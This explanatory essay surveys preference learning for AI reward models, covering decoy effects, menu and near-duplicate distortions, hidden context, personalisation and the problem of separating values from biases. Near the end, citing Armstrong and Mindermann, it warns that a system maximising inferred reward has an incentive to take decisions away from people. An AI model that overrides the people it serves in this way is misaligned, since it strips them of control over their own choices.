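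Simonson and Tversky suggest that people compare the options with each other and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. For example, suppose the cameras are one step apart in both price and quality, and a step of disadvantage counts twice as much as a step of advantage. When only the cheapest and middle cameras are offered, each has one step of advantage and one of disadvantage, so both score −1. When the most expensive camera is added, the middle one is one step from each of the others and scores −2 in total. The cheapest scores −1 against the middle camera and −2 against the most expensive, for a total of −3, so the middle camera now scores higher.

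### Which effects are evidence about individuals

A group can break IIA even if each member has a fixed ranking, as the dog lovers and cat lovers do. Similarly, three people with consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle. But such a group cannot break regularity. Anyone with a fixed ranking who picks the cheaper Panasonic from three ovens would also pick it from two, so adding the third oven cannot increase its share of buyers. The attraction effect is therefore much better evidence than the similarity effect that individuals' preferences depend on the menu.

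The scope of the attraction effect is less clear. It appears most reliably when numbers describe the options, such as a quality rating of 60. It often disappears when people taste the drinks they are choosing between or judge a hotel room from a photograph. Reading two answers from a chatbot seems closer to tasting a drink than to comparing ratings, so decoys may affect that choice less. The similarity effect requires only that options resemble each other, as a chatbot's answers to the same prompt often do.

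Even when people see only two options at a time, earlier options can still affect their choice, because they may remember them. Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. Some first saw pairs of gifts in which an extra coupon cost $5 in cash, and others saw pairs in which it cost $15. Everyone then chose between gifts in which it cost $10. In the first group, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% in the second. Someone who labels hundreds of pairs of chatbot answers could be influenced by earlier pairs in the same way.

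AI judges might also respond to decoys, but the early evidence is mixed. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gave language models, now several generations old, choices between products such as phones and cars. With a decoy present, one of the models, Flan-T5, chose the option the decoy was meant to help 20 percentage points more often when that option was the cheaper one, but 18 points less often when it was the more expensive one.

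### How a longer menu can reward the less popular answer

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, but developers can also show people several answers and ask for the best. For example, a customer service worker may pick one of several replies that a language model suggests, and developers can train the model on those choices. The standard method applies Luce's rule to all the answers shown, so each answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to exp(its score).

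*RLHF and IIA* gives an example in which adding an answer to the menu reverses the reward model's ranking, although nobody's preferences change. Suppose 60% of people prefer informative answers, 40% prefer concise ones, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. If the menu has one answer of each kind, the informative one gets 60% of the choices, and a reward model that matches these percentages scores it higher by log(60/40), or 0.41. If we add a second informative answer, the two split their supporters and get 30% each, while the concise answer still gets 40%. To match the new percentages, the reward model must score the concise answer higher than either informative one, by log(40/30), or 0.29.

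The paper tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges. It was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more the other 70%. The simulated judges chose one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, however many of them were offered.

The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and another on 800 menus, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They then tested both reward models on new pairs. The one trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher and predicted about 70% of the judges' choices. The one trained on menus tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher and predicted fewer than half, which is worse than guessing.

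In a menu of four, GPT-3.5's answer gets 30% of the choices and each of GPT-4's three answers gets about 23%. If those odds stayed the same with only one GPT-4 answer on the menu, GPT-3.5's answer would win 56% of the time. It actually wins about 30%.

*RLHF and IIA* also proves a general result for two kinds of answer. With enough data, the learned reward favours the less popular kind if the popular kind's average share of the answers, in menus that contain both kinds, is larger than the share of people who prefer it. In a pair with one answer of each kind, the popular kind's share of the answers is always 50%, so the reward agrees with the majority. But if the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, popular answers make up an average of 66% of the answers in menus of four that contain both kinds. If only 60% of people prefer the popular kind, the reward then favours the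 other. A starting model that already writes what most people want can therefore cause the failure, because people who prefer the popular kind divide their choices among several answers. Direct preference optimisation fails under the same condition.

The paper says this flaw is "not pronounced" when the reward model learns from pairs, as it usually does. The experiment also used a single prompt, although the researchers say others gave similar results, and its simulated judges were nearly indifferent between answers of the same kind. It shows what training does when judges behave this way, but not how often people do.

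The paper suggests converting each choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices. The simplest conversion counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, but this does not help in the Oppenheimer example. The concise answer gains three wins when a judge picks it but takes only one loss when a judge picks an informative answer. With 30% of judges preferring it, it averages 0.9 wins and 0.7 losses per menu, which is again a win rate of 56%. Asking judges to rank all four answers would work better. The 70% who prefer informative answers would rank the concise one last, giving it three losses, and its win rate would be the correct 30%.

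Some training methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. *Inclusive learning* aims to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and uses the probability of each exact wording as its strength in the Luce formula. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can word in 100 ways. To match these comparisons, the model makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The first idea has a total weight of 10 × 1.5 = 15 against 100, so the model expresses it 13% of the time instead of 60%. *RLHF and IIA* suggests that the method would favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

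The usual policy objective avoids this problem because it only scales the starting model's probabilities up or down according to the scores. If the starting model spreads an idea's probability over 100 wordings with equal scores, their total probability rises or falls just as it would if the idea had a single wording.

### How near-duplicates change scores learned from pairs

Paraphrases can still distort a reward model trained on pairs, because they change which opponents each response faces. In the three-option example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. Suppose the language model that supplies the responses writes several versions of C, which people find equally good. If people compare all pairs equally often, the average win rates are as follows:

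| Versions of C | A | B | Each version of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Fitted scores follow these averages (the Borda scores), so having nine versions of C reverses the whole order. B now comes first, even though it still loses to A 90% of the time. A's big win over B is now only one of its ten comparisons, and the other nine are narrow losses to versions of C.

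If the percentages fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly, adding equally good paraphrases would not change the scores of the original responses. Adding them can distort those scores when the percentages have a cyclic component, even if the majorities form no cycle.

Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates are common in this kind of data because a language model's responses to a prompt tend to be variations on a few answers, differing mainly in wording, order or length. Developers can merge exact copies, but close paraphrases are harder to detect. The number of versions of each answer in the data depends on how developers sample and filter the responses, not on what people prefer.

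They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who define what it means for a method to be robust. Adding a response that is close enough to an existing one should give the two nearly equal scores and should barely change anyone else's. Standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test. To pass it, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight that reflects how unusual it is:

1. Represent the possible responses as points in a space where similar responses are close together.
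2. Assign every point in the space to the nearest response in the data.
3. Weight each response by the share of the space assigned to it.
4. Multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses, and add a small penalty for large scores.

If nine versions of C share the space that a single version had, each gets a ninth of that version's weight. Together they then count as one response, and A comes first again.

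The proof that this works assumes that people's preferences change only slightly between nearby responses, so it depends on how developers measure distance. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "This drug is not safe in pregnancy" differ by only one word, so a measure based on wording would treat them as versions of one answer. The weights can also give too much influence to a bizarre response, because a response with no close neighbours represents a large part of the space.

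### Models that take the menu into account

Instead of protecting fixed scores from the menu, a model can let each option's score depend on it. The *context-dependent random utility model* of Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, keeps Luce's formula but calculates the scores differently:

score of X in a menu = sum of u(X, Z) over every other option Z in the menu.

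Each number u(X, Z) is the effect on X of having Z on the menu, minus Z's appeal. Without menu effects, an option's score is minus the total appeal of its rivals, so the most appealing option still scores highest. In the microwave example, the log-odds of choosing the Emerson over the cheaper Panasonic fell from 0.28 to −0.80 when the third oven was added. The model can reproduce this if u(Emerson, third oven) is 1.08 lower than u(cheaper Panasonic, third oven). If each oven had a fixed score, these two numbers would have to be equal.

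For n options, the model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters, compared with n − 1 for fixed scores. With 10 options, that is 89 instead of 9. A model that allowed any choice probabilities in every menu would need 4,097. This model needs fewer because it assumes that the effects of the other options simply add up. For larger sets, Seshadri and colleagues give each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them. The number u(X, Z) is then the sum of the products of matching entries in X's first list and Z's second. With 100 options and lists of two numbers, this takes 400 parameters instead of 9,899.

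Seshadri and colleagues prove that nobody can identify the model's parameters from menus that are all the same size. The usual preference datasets contain only pairs, so they cannot show how a third answer would affect people's choices. To learn that, a developer would also have to collect some choices from longer menus.

Neural networks can apply the same idea to options they have never seen. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, propose two designs. The first scores each option on its own, then adds the average effect of the other options. The second averages the representations of all the options into a summary of the menu, then scores each option using that summary. The second is faster for long menus because it doesn't have to examine every pair.

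Both designs did far better than models with fixed scores on artificial tasks that require comparing options. When the task was to pick out every point that no other point in the set dominates, the two designs had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 and 0.91, and the best model with fixed scores had 0.61. The differences were much smaller on real data. The better design scored 0.20 against 0.16 on hotel searches, and 0.46 against 0.44 and 0.55 against 0.52 on two sets of web searches. Pfannschmidt and colleagues conclude that the real datasets contain only a limited amount of context-dependence.

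*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the researcher limit how complicated the menu effects can be. A first-order effect is the influence of one other option, as in Seshadri and colleagues' model. A second-order effect is the joint influence of two other options, as when a camera gains appeal only if both a cheaper and a more expensive one are present. In the basic version of DeepHalo, each layer of the network adds one order, so a two-layer network cannot represent effects above second order.

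The table shows the average loss on choices that the researchers held back from training. The first-order model is equivalent to Seshadri and colleagues'.

| Data | Fixed scores | First-order effects | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to work, San Francisco | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Travel to shops, San Francisco | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

For travel to work, the model with fixed scores typically gave the option people chose a probability of 39%, while DeepHalo gave it 45%. For hotel bookings, the probability rose only from 46% to 47%. First-order effects account for most of the improvement in all three datasets. On the shopping trips, limiting DeepHalo to second-order effects barely changed its fit, raising the loss only from 1.533 to 1.534.

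Seshadri and colleagues had found that the San Francisco data violate IIA, with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. But some of the improvement may reflect differences between people. Commuters with a car have driving on their menu, and they may also feel differently about buses than commuters without one. A model that responds to the menu can therefore fit better because the menu is related to who is choosing, even if adding an option would not change anybody's preferences.

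Much of the improvement can also come from describing the options better. On 81,086 London journeys, a standard model with fixed scores had a loss of 0.864. A neural network that used each option's features but ignored the rest of the menu reduced this to 0.683, and DeepHalo reduced it to 0.643. Modeling the menu therefore contributed less than a fifth of the total improvement. None of these datasets contains chatbot answers, so the size of menu effects on choices between them is unknown.

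## What happens when preferences depend on circumstances the model does not see?

Hidden context is any fact that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as whether a commuter owns a car. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that the data used to train reward models almost always involves hidden context. Developers usually combine judgements from many labellers without including in the model's input who made each one. Two labellers may also interpret the same instructions differently, and one labeller's preferences may change with the day of the week.

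The purpose of a request is often hidden too. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, point out that doctors and patients may need different answers to the same medical question, and that good advice about etiquette varies from place to place. A labeller who sees only the question has to guess the context, which may be one reason labellers agree only about 65% of the time in some datasets.

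### When the pooled score and the average utility disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' judgements. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that leaving the grant out has a utility of 0 for everyone, and that each group's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly:

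| Group | Share of judges | Utility of mentioning the grant | Chance of preferring the mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | −1 | 27% |
| Low income | 20% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.2 on average | 41.5% |

A reward model trained on the pooled judgements scores the mention 0.34 lower than the omission, although the mention's average utility is 1.2 higher. However much the low-income students gain from the mention, the most they can do is choose it every time. If they gained only 3, they would still choose it 95% of the time. The mention's share of the pooled judgements would fall only from 41.5% to 40.6%, but its average utility would fall to −0.2, making the omission better on average.

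If judges never make mistakes, gains of 3 and 10 produce identical data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in this case no method can always recover the order of the average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons. Mistakes can help, because people make fewer of them when they care more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many choices by one person who fits the Bradley-Terry model would reveal that person's utilities. But if the data don't identify the judges, and each may have judged only one pair, nobody can sort them into groups and fit each group separately.

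The two measures agree in some cases. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option's utility, the pooled scores usually put the options in the right order. They can get the order wrong when the context affects some options much more than others, as with the grant.

Average utility is not always the better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous, and pooling limits that group's influence.

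Pooling also gives judges a reason to lie, because it ranks options by their Borda scores. In the earlier example with three colours, red wins with a Borda score of 70% to blue's 60%, even though three of the five judges like blue best. If those three pretend to like red least, red falls to 40% and blue wins.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. One version outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve. Another divides the scale into fixed levels and outputs a probability for each. The chance that X beats Y is the chance that a score drawn from X's range is higher than one drawn from Y's. For bell curves, this is

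P(X beats Y) = Φ((mean of X − mean of Y) / √(variance of X + variance of Y)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose X's mean is 1 higher than Y's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, X wins 92% of the time, but if both are 2, it wins only 64%. A response with a wide spread has win rates closer to 50% against strong and weak opponents alike, which is how training can detect it. The spread represents the effect of hidden context, so collecting more data does not make it disappear.

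The researchers first tried this on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss makes the utility either twice the number or zero, so the average utility equals the number and option 1 is best on average. Standard training instead gave the highest scores to options just below 0.8. Option 0.79 has a Borda score of 89%, but option 0.9 has only 50%, because it loses to everything below 0.8 when its utility is zero. The distributional model correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of scores.

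They then used a dataset from Anthropic of judgements about chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, labellers had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which criterion applied.

To see whether this mattered, the researchers used *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate below is the share of jailbreaks for which a reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of comparisons on harmless prompts in which the reward model gave the higher score to the response that labellers judged more helpful. The cautious versions rank responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores instead of the mean.

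| Training labels | Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Bell curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Fixed levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Fixed levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread reduced the jailbreak rate only when combined with caution, which penalises a response that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other. Caution would not help in the Pell Grant example. Most students mildly dislike the mention and nobody objects to the omission, so a cautious system would leave the grant out.

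The spread in scores did reveal that the labels mixed two criteria. The share of the variation that came from differences between responses, rather than from hidden context, was 0.89 for the bell-curve model with helpfulness labels and 0.77 with harmlessness labels, but 0.53 with both. For the model with fixed levels, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two models gave such different figures for the same labels, a developer with a single mixed dataset could not easily tell whether 0.53 was low.

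A wide spread also doesn't identify what is missing. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) said that its main use is to alert developers that they should look at their data more carefully and perhaps record more of the context.

### Giving the model the context

Pitis and colleagues give the reward model the context as an explicit input. The system first infers the context, then scores the responses given that context. They prove that the system's error is at most the sum of two terms, one for each step.

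Suppose a child asks why the sky is blue, and an explanation with a flashlight should score 2 points higher than one about the physics of light. When the model is told that the user is a child, it scores the flashlight explanation 1.5 points higher, an error of 0.5. If it wrongly guesses that the user is a scientist, it scores the flashlight explanation 1 point lower than the physics one, an error of 3. The wrong guess adds 2.5 points to the error.

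A more specific context makes responses easier to score but is harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is the second one". Scoring would then be trivial, but working out the context would be as hard as finding the best response.

To test the scoring step separately, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which the context alone decides which response is better. In one, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. Each is better under one of two criteria, or in one of two scenarios that describe why a student needs the essay. Without the context, every model was right about half the time. With it, the results were as follows:

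| Judge | Given a criterion | Given a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such examples | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97% | 95% |

These models are now several generations old, and some of them failed to follow even blunt instructions. When the researchers told the models to rate bad responses higher, the small Llama 3 Instruct model still preferred the originally better response in 86.5% of one dataset's comparisons. The specially trained Mistral model did so in 29.3% of them.

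Inferring the context was harder. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the trained model agreed with people 77.2% of the time without context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, agreement rose only to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response the person had chosen, but a context written that way may reveal the person's choice.

A record of someone's earlier choices is a fairer source of the missing context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to infer each profile from a sample of those choices. The reward model's average accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Real people may be less consistent than a language model following a written profile.

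### Personalised reward models since 2025

Newer work focuses on inferring a person's tastes from their earlier choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each user's comparisons into a reference set, from which the model infers what the user likes, and a target set, to which it applies that inference.

Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate reward model. LoRe, a 2025 method, therefore learns a small set of scores that all users share and gives each user their own weights. If the shared scores measured brevity, warmth and technical depth, for instance, a new user would need only three weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) also separates shared preferences from individual differences, and predicts choices more accurately than LoRe. It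 uses much broader data than Pitis and colleagues had, including one dataset of 1,500 people in 75 countries and another of 15,000 people in five countries.

The weights can also depend on the prompt, since someone may want brevity in an email and depth in a tutorial. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) studies reward models with several scoring components and a router that sets their weights for each input. These models learn the components from ordinary comparisons, without extra labels for the criteria.

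Another approach is to describe the context in words. *P-GenRM* (2026) turns a user's history into a written persona and a rubric. On a test with users who had little history, its 8-billion-parameter model achieved a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 for a general model of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.62 for one about 30 times larger. Shan and Shao treat writing a rubric as a guess about which criteria apply. A system can sample several rubrics instead of relying on one, whose flaws a policy may learn to exploit.

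The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to add the user's past comparisons to the prompt, but *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that reward models are poor at picking up preferences from them. It proposes training the model briefly on each user's comparisons at the time of use. Standard tests can miss this weakness because, according to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), they mostly measure general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, on which a model can do well without adapting to anyone.

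This research mostly keeps utility functions but changes who or what they belong to. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, assumes that each type of person has a reward function and makes choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model. Such a model can explain a cycle that arises because three judges each use a different criterion. It cannot explain a cycle in the choices of a single judge who always picks the answer that wins on more criteria, because that judge's circumstances stay the same and only the answers being compared change.

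### Writing the context into the option

Some philosophers reply that the alternative can be part of the option's description too. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. Staying at home is therefore really two options, and a utility function can represent his preferences:

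- home when the alternative is Rome: 4
- Rome: 3
- mountaineering: 2
- home when the alternative is mountaineering, which is cowardly: 1

The same approach works when a longer menu changes someone's choice. In an example from Amartya Sen, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines after learning that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine. The person has learned something about the host from the longer menu, so tea is no longer the same option.

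On this view, a preference seems to depend on context only because the options are described too coarsely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome argues that if the context changes how a person sees an option, the description should include it, and otherwise the context should not affect the preference. Either way, preferences over fully described options are transitive.

The difficulty is that this can rescue *any* choices. Take the three-option example, with its majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%. If we treat each option as a different one depending on its opponent, these scores reproduce all three percentages:

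| Pair | Score of the winner | Score of the loser |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2.2 | 0 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0 |
| C against A | 0.4 | 0 |

If B had beaten A 90% of the time instead, we could have swapped the two scores in the first row. No percentages could prove such a utility function wrong. We also can't use the scores for these pairs to predict how A would do against a new option D, or what people would choose from A, B and C together. Ten options make 45 pairs, and this function needs a separate gap between scores for each pair, while a function with one score per option needs only nine gaps.

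Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, recall that Amos Tversky gave this warning in 1975. They add that axioms rescued by redescription hold only trivially. Once tea alone and tea alongside cocaine count as different options, the two menus no longer overlap in the way the consistency condition requires, so no choice could violate it.

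A useful description has to apply to many choices. "Wood when cold" does, because someone who is cold may choose between wood and bricks, blankets or coal, and the score for "wood when cold" has to fit all of those choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions limiting descriptions by choosing the one that best balances fit and simplicity. For models of attitudes such as regret, Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the detailed options and restricting the utility function instead. A developer can test such restrictions by checking whether the model predicts choices that were not in its training data.

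### Broome's limit

Broome's limit concerns which differences people *ought* to care about. He proposes that we count two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could justify a preference, and otherwise as the same. If staying at home really is cowardly when Maurice could go climbing, Maurice may count staying at home with that option and staying at home without it as two outcomes.

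Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. The return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else Herb could have bought. If only return can justify his preferences, then Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen is the same option as Fiat when the alternative is Renault, and his preferences are cyclic.

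Applied to preference data, Broome's principle would allow an explanation's score to depend on whether it is for a child or a scientist, but not on whether it is shown first or second. Some AI judges' verdicts do depend on the order, so a model might still need the order as an input to predict them accurately, even though it is not a good reason for a preference.

Filipović objects that it is often unclear which differences qualify. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would feel silly if he turned down a trip to the mountains and then watched a documentary about them at home. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. If it doesn't count, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something he cares about. Deciding what counts requires a theory of what is worth caring about, which rules of consistency cannot provide.

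James Dreier instead relies on the person's own preferences. We could ask Maurice whether he would prefer home to mountaineering if staying at home were not cowardly. If he would not, his preferences are cyclic after all. Filipović replies that Herb could pass a similar test by sincerely preferring "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. Filipović would rather stop redescribing options and accept that reason requires transitivity in only some areas of choice.

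Writing the judge's identity into the option creates a further problem, because it treats "this answer, judged by a low-income student" as something a person could choose. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that economists are wrong to treat what causes a preference as part of what the person prefers. A low income may cause a student to want information about the Pell Grant, but the student is choosing between answers, not between incomes. The student's choices therefore cannot show whether including that information matters more to them than leaving it out matters to someone richer. Broome concludes that comparisons between people need some other basis.

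The average of 1.2 in the Pell Grant example is meaningful only if such a comparison is valid. A personalised reward model could learn each group's scores accurately, but the gaps between a group's scores would measure how consistently that group chooses. Averaging scores across groups would treat consistency as a measure of how much each student stands to gain.

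## Can the departures be treated as errors around a hidden utility function?

Someone whose choices contain a cycle or a reversal may still have a utility function but have acted on it badly, because they were tired, tempted, misinformed or not looking closely. If so, a learner should keep the utility function and add a model of the errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

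This approach works perfectly if the learner knows what the errors are, but finding that out is the hard part. In the earlier example with unequal attention, the log-odds were 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, and the judges' attention to those pairs was 0.4, 0.2 and 2. Dividing each log-odds by the attention gives 1, 2 and 1, which are the true gaps in value.

### Inferring preferences from someone who gives in to temptation

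Most models of behaviour over time assume *exponential discounting*, in which each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People often behave more as if they used *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value by 1 + k × delay. If k is 1 and delay is measured in days, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

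Suppose Alice values lunch at a vegetarian café at 12 and a doughnut at 6, and discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the delay in minutes. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is three minutes away and the café, further along the same road, is five. The doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the café 12/6 = 2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, still two minutes away, is worth 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but expects that she would buy the doughnut if she passed the shop. She takes a six-minute route that avoids it, although this lowers the café's initial value to 12/7, or about 1.7.

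Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences from walks like these. It considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, calculates how likely each is to produce the observed walks, and updates the probability of each combination. In one test, an imaginary person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking a detour like Beth's. A standard model infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as a random mistake. The program gave a 59% chance that they prefer the café, because avoiding temptation explains the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

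Both figures are close to half, and other people's guesses are a weak standard of accuracy. Still, the test shows that a reasonable observer can infer a preference for the option chosen less often.

The program's inference depends on which errors it models. If the detour leads past a noodle shop that is closed, perhaps the person wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. When the researchers gave no information about what the person knew or usually liked, both the program and the human participants rated mistaken beliefs as a more plausible explanation than temptation.

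### When bias makes preferences easier to infer

Biased behaviour can reveal more than faultless behaviour. If the commuter in the earlier example never erred, taking the park every morning would reveal only the minimum value they place on the park. Occasional errors let the learner estimate the value itself, provided they are rarer when more is at stake.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this advantage is quite general. They simulated eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and hyperbolic discounting, in small random environments. With enough data, seven of the eight, at least at some strengths, made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

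They also simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed, but short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. Watching a short-sighted driver provided about half of the information needed to identify the right reward function among four candidates, while watching a far-sighted driver provided almost none.

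The learner gets this benefit only if its model of the bias is right. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, under which people are more likely to take better actions, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a bigger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two rewards are about equally good. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to avoid the worst of these mistakes.

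All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that checking an inference requires knowing the person's true reward function, which for real people can itself only be inferred.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

This is more than a practical difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. They observe that *any* reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to suit it. The daily smoker's behaviour has at least four explanations:

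| What the smoker values | How the smoker chooses |
|---|---|
| Health more than cigarettes | Sensibly, except when tempted |
| Exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| The opposite of what they do | As badly as possible |

Watching the smoker for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all four explanations still fit. Acting on the wrong one can lead to a large loss, because whatever a system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

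When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any full explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The explanation "they value exactly what they do" needs only that program and perhaps a line or two more, and the explanations in the last two rows are just as short.

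The sensible explanation in the first row is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and why. For instance, people will pay more for something after thinking of an irrelevant large number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore probably favour the silly explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. They argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer, because people disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding.

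Even if they are wrong about that, simplicity has a second problem. We can take the sensible explanation, reverse everything the smoker values, and have the planner reverse those values back before choosing. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the smoker wants to be healthy or ill.

A learner therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People clearly share some of these, since they often agree about each other's motives. But a single obvious assumption may not be enough. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out that a smoker always chooses as badly as possible, but not that the smoker values exactly what they do. To rule that out, we also have to assume that some kinds of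 behaviour are mistakes. Evans and colleagues' program assumes that mistakes come from false beliefs, impatience or random error.

Evidence about *how* someone decides can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and she calls when Bob bets as if his is stronger. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wants the money. To see this in a human brain, though, we would first have to work out which activity represents the cards.

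A system that treats departures as errors also has a reason to overrule people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if someone pursues their own goals imperfectly, a system that maximises their inferred reward can get more of it by taking the decision away from them. If the supposed error was really a preference, the person gains nothing from being overruled.

### Which wrong models do little harm?

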